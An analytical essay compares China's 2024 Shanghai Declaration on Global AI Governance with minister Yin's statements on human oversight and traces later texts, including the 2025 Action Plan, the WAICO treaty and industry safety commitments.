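WAIC's organisers released the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance on 4 July 2024, two days before Xinhua quoted Yin on human oversight. The Declaration is much more detailed than what is known of Yin's speech. The two overlap on several subjects, mostly because both reused older official wording.

### Who issued it and what force it has

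China Daily's *Shanghai sees moves to make AI benefit all* (2024) reports that Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai, released the Declaration at the opening ceremony, and it names the city as the issuer. *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024), the Chinese Foreign Ministry's official summary of Premier Li Qiang's speech that day, names the conference instead. Both can be right, because the city and several central ministries ran the conference together. UNIDO (2024), the UN's industrial development agency, lists Yin's ministry, MOST, among the co-hosts, but no known source identifies the Declaration's drafters or connects Yin with the drafting.

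No state is known to have signed the Declaration. The English text, the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), lists no signatories. It uses "we" throughout, with verbs such as "agree", "resolve" and "decide", but never identifies who "we" are. It ends by looking forward to "positive responses from governments", which suggests that governments had not already adopted it.

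The Declaration also lacks usual treaty provisions such as a ratification procedure or a date of entry into force. It sets no deadlines and creates no follow-up body. It is best understood as a political statement by the Chinese hosts that guests could welcome without taking on any obligations.

### The five parts of the text

The Shanghai Declaration discusses development first and at the greatest length. It calls for more AI research for fields such as healthcare, education and farming, and promises to monitor the effect on jobs. For industry, it proposes starting with manufacturing, logistics and mining. It also calls for countries to share research resources, distribute AI infrastructure fairly and "avoid technical barriers".

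Two passages in this part protect national governments. Under the first, data should flow freely "in accordance with the law", which lets each country restrict it. Under the second, companies that sell AI abroad should obey the receiving country's laws and respect its social system. This would cover both China's content rules and the European Union's AI Act.

The safety part of the Shanghai Declaration is mostly about data security, privacy and crime. It encourages countries to test AI systems according to their level of risk, so that a medical system would face stricter checks than a music recommender. It also encourages ethics reviews of scientific work, asks industry to write its own norms, and calls on governments to act together against AI disinformation and terrorists who use AI. The Shanghai Declaration mentions "controllability" twice without defining it, and does not discuss AI escaping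 human control, although Zhou Bowen raised that danger at the same conference.

The Shanghai Declaration supports the United Nations as the "main channel" for AI governance and calls for more representation for developing countries. It also calls for countries to share their methods for testing and certifying AI, and for stronger accountability, but doesn't specify who would be accountable to whom.

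The last two parts are short. One is a promise to improve public education about AI and to use public consultation and social surveys to give ordinary people a say in decisions about it. The other is about using AI for sustainable development and for services such as elderly care.

### Yin's statements beside the Declaration

The table also covers what Yin said outside the conference.

| Subject | The Declaration | Yin | Who said it |
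|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | People decide and supervise when AI is used to prevent AI risks | People must always oversee AI (WAIC 2024) | Both, in different senses |
| Innovation | Joint research and shared resources | Deeper scientific cooperation (WAIC 2025), and much more elsewhere | Both |
| Computing infrastructure | Fair distribution | Better chips, and more computing for scientists (elsewhere) | At WAIC, only the Declaration; elsewhere both, with different aims |
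| Technical barriers | Countries should avoid them | Technological monopolies are a major challenge (WAIC 2025) | Both, roughly |
| Risk-based testing | Tests according to level of risk | No known statement | Only the Declaration |
| United Nations | The main channel for governance | No known statement | Only the Declaration |
| Voice of developing countries | More representation | "AI divides" are a major challenge (WAIC 2025) | Only the Declaration, though Yin raised the related gap in access |
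| Technological self-reliance | Absent | A national priority (elsewhere) | Only Yin |

The Declaration's phrase on human oversight is narrower than Yin's, although the two at first look like the closest match. "Human decision-making and supervision" appears in a sentence about using AI to prevent AI risks. If a platform runs a program to detect faked videos, then under the Declaration a person should supervise the program and decide what to do about the videos it flags. Yin's sentence would also apply to the AI system that made the videos.

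On computing, the Shanghai Declaration deals with how countries share existing resources, whereas Yin has mostly talked about what China needs to build. An African government that wants time on a large data centre would benefit if the Declaration's promise were kept. Yin's chip programme offers that government nothing directly, though it might eventually be able to buy cheaper Chinese chips.

A government barrier such as an export ban also differs from a monopoly, which a company can gain simply by having the best product. Chinese officials tend to treat the two as one complaint, so it is fair to call the remarks and the declaration a rough match on this point.

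The entries marked "only the Declaration" are the least certain. Yin may well have mentioned the UN in 2025, since Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the same meeting that China supported the UN "in playing the core role", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

### Where the shared wording comes from

Much of the Declaration comes from the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in October 2023. The Initiative already included the "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", the demand for equal rights, opportunities and rules for all countries, and the call for more "representation and voice" for developing countries. The Declaration repeats these phrases almost unchanged and lists the same dangerous users: terrorists, extremists and transnational criminal groups.

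The Declaration keeps the Initiative's request for technology that people can review, monitor and trace, but drops the demand for human control that appears in the same sentence of the Initiative. The Initiative also opposes exclusive groups, "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". Of that passage, the Declaration keeps only the mild line about technical barriers. It also omits the Initiative's passage on military AI.

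The hosts may have wanted a text that foreign guests could accept without taking sides against Washington, which would explain the softer language on monopolies. But few governments would have objected to a mention of human control, so this does not explain why the text leaves it out.

Yin raised both of these missing subjects, human oversight in 2024 and monopolies in 2025. On these points he was closer to the Initiative than to the Declaration. Concordia AI reports that he discussed the Initiative in his 2025 remarks.

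Li Qiang's speech of 4 July 2024 is the other main source. The foreign ministry's summary gives three proposals:

- deepen cooperation on innovation, through joint research, data flows across borders and free trade in equipment;
- promote inclusive development, with help for poorer countries and cheap AI services for small businesses and the public;
- strengthen joint governance, by coordinating national strategies, rules and technical standards and setting up an international mechanism open to all.

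A year later, the high-level meeting that Yin chaired covered the same three headings, slightly reworded. Li had spoken of a "digital divide" in 2024, and by 2025 officials were calling it an "AI divide". Yin used the meeting's term when he complained of "AI divides".

Very little of Yin's known language at WAIC is therefore his own. His call for nations to work together is also in the Initiative, which describes AI governance as a common task for all countries. The exceptions are his choice of subject and the structure of his 2024 sentence, in which he conceded that people see AI differently before claiming a consensus. Neither the Declaration nor the summary of Li's speech includes the demand for human control, so Yin or his speechwriters went back to a stronger idea than those in the conference's main texts, though it may have been only a small part of the speech.

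### From the Action Plan to a new organisation

At the 2025 conference, China released the Global AI Governance Action Plan, whose 13 proposals are more specific than the Declaration. For example, the plan expands the Declaration's call for risk-based testing into a proposal for shared platforms whose safety tests different countries would recognise. Concordia AI also lists among the plan's measures emergency response, a global system for sharing information about threats, more money for research on how AI models work internally, and safety guidelines for open-source developers.

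The plan also gives the UN more specific work than the Declaration, which describes it only as the "main channel". The plan supports the early launch of a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN General Assembly set the terms for both in August 2025, and the dialogue first met in July 2026, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. China can't take much credit for the two bodies, because other governments had already proposed or supported them.

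The largest change came on 16 July 2026, when 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called it a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative. The agreement commits the organisation to the purposes of the UN Charter, according to China Daily's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

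Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed later, on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, lists 37 states, mostly in Asia, Africa and Latin America. The list does not include the United States, Japan, India or any EU country.

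George Chen, an analyst quoted in Ng and Chan's *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (2026), sees WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates AI supply chains. At the UN a week before the WAICO treaty was signed, American officials argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*.

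WAICO addresses Yin's concern about "AI divides" more than his concern about oversight. Under the agreement, it will match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, train people, encourage open-source work and coordinate strategies, rules and standards. Its purposes include dealing with AI risks together, but its work is limited to civilian AI. SESEC points out that most members have limited technology of their own, and leaves open whether they will help shape the standards or adopt China's.

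In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, his keynote the day after the signing, Xi (2026) repeated the demand for human control and added that governments should keep improving their measures "to forestall loss of control". He also objected to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, an old Chinese complaint about American restrictions. He promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses over five years, and said 30 countries would get access to a Chinese AI system for weather warnings.

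The chair's statement from the same conference goes further on safety than the Declaration did. In Jiemian's English text, *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, human control reappears in the seventh of 15 points. The next point calls on leading companies to put guardrails on large language models and to release their most advanced models safely. The statement also calls for clear limits on what AI agents may decide, ways to trace their actions, and global arrangements for emergencies.

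Yin's 2024 sentence would fit more easily into the 2026 statement than into the Declaration released the week he spoke. The Declaration was the exception among these documents. The demand was already in the 2023 Initiative, so Yin was not ahead of his government in making it.

### Whether anyone carries the words out

Critics often say that these texts assign nobody to carry them out. Concordia AI pointed out that the Action Plan names no government body to implement it and no clear mechanism for doing so. It added that the plan was published under the conference's name, not directly by the central government. 刘, writing on the news site Huanqiu, reports that the foreign ministry released the plan, which gives it somewhat more official weight but does not make the ministry responsible for its results.

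The same criticism applies to Yin's sentence, to the Declaration and to the chair's statement, whose points are mostly about what "we should" do.

WAICO partly meets the objection, because it will have a Council to take decisions and a Secretariat to carry them out. But enforcement is not among its listed functions, and a member can leave on a year's notice. Magliveras thinks it could still produce binding principles, and that this would matter because the UN's own AI initiatives cannot. He also sees a weakness in its rules, which could let two countries decide for the whole organisation in the early days, because the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications and a quorum is two-thirds of the members. No known source confirms that three countries have ratified the agreement yet.

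China's defenders can point to its domestic rules, which do have an agency to administer them. In Shanghai alone, 137 large models have passed the filing that CAC requires for public chatbots, according to STCSM, the city's science and technology commission. Ke Jixin also promised faster work on standards in July 2026, China Daily reported. The Declaration had already encouraged ethics reviews like those in his pilot programme.

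This is good evidence that China can enforce AI rules when it wants to, but weaker evidence that it is carrying out the Declaration. China's rules for public chatbots took effect in August 2023, almost a year before the Declaration, and they do nothing to fulfill the promises made to other countries, such as a fair distribution of infrastructure. It is easier to hold Xi to his offer of 5,000 training places, because that offer has a number and a deadline.

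For the most advanced models, China has relied largely on voluntary promises. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance under CAICT, a state research institute. Their promises included setting up safety teams, testing their models and being open about how the models work. An updated version in July 2025 added a promise to take part in international discussions and a call for better assessment of how people could misuse AI in high-risk settings, but dropped the earlier references to agents and robots.

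It is unclear which companies back the new version. Concordia AI reports that five companies joined the original 17, while AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes DeepSeek as conspicuously absent from the second round. The two accounts may differ on whether the earlier signatures carried over.

Outsiders also have few ways to check whether the companies keep their word. CAICT's website summarises 43 common practices, but Concordia AI found them fairly generic, with little detail about any one company. AI Frontiers reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed similar international commitments at the Seoul AI summit had fulfilled them by 2025, though companies elsewhere also had a mixed record. The association that represents China in international discussions of AI safety had no staff or budget of its own at that time.

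The most concrete work has come from Zhou Bowen's Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2025, it published a framework with Concordia AI that sets red lines for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI systems that copy themselves. The researchers then tested 18 models against those lines. AI Frontiers called this a significant step but judged that such work in China was still far less developed than in the United States and Britain. As a research institute, the laboratory can publish a bad result but cannot stop a company from releasing the model.
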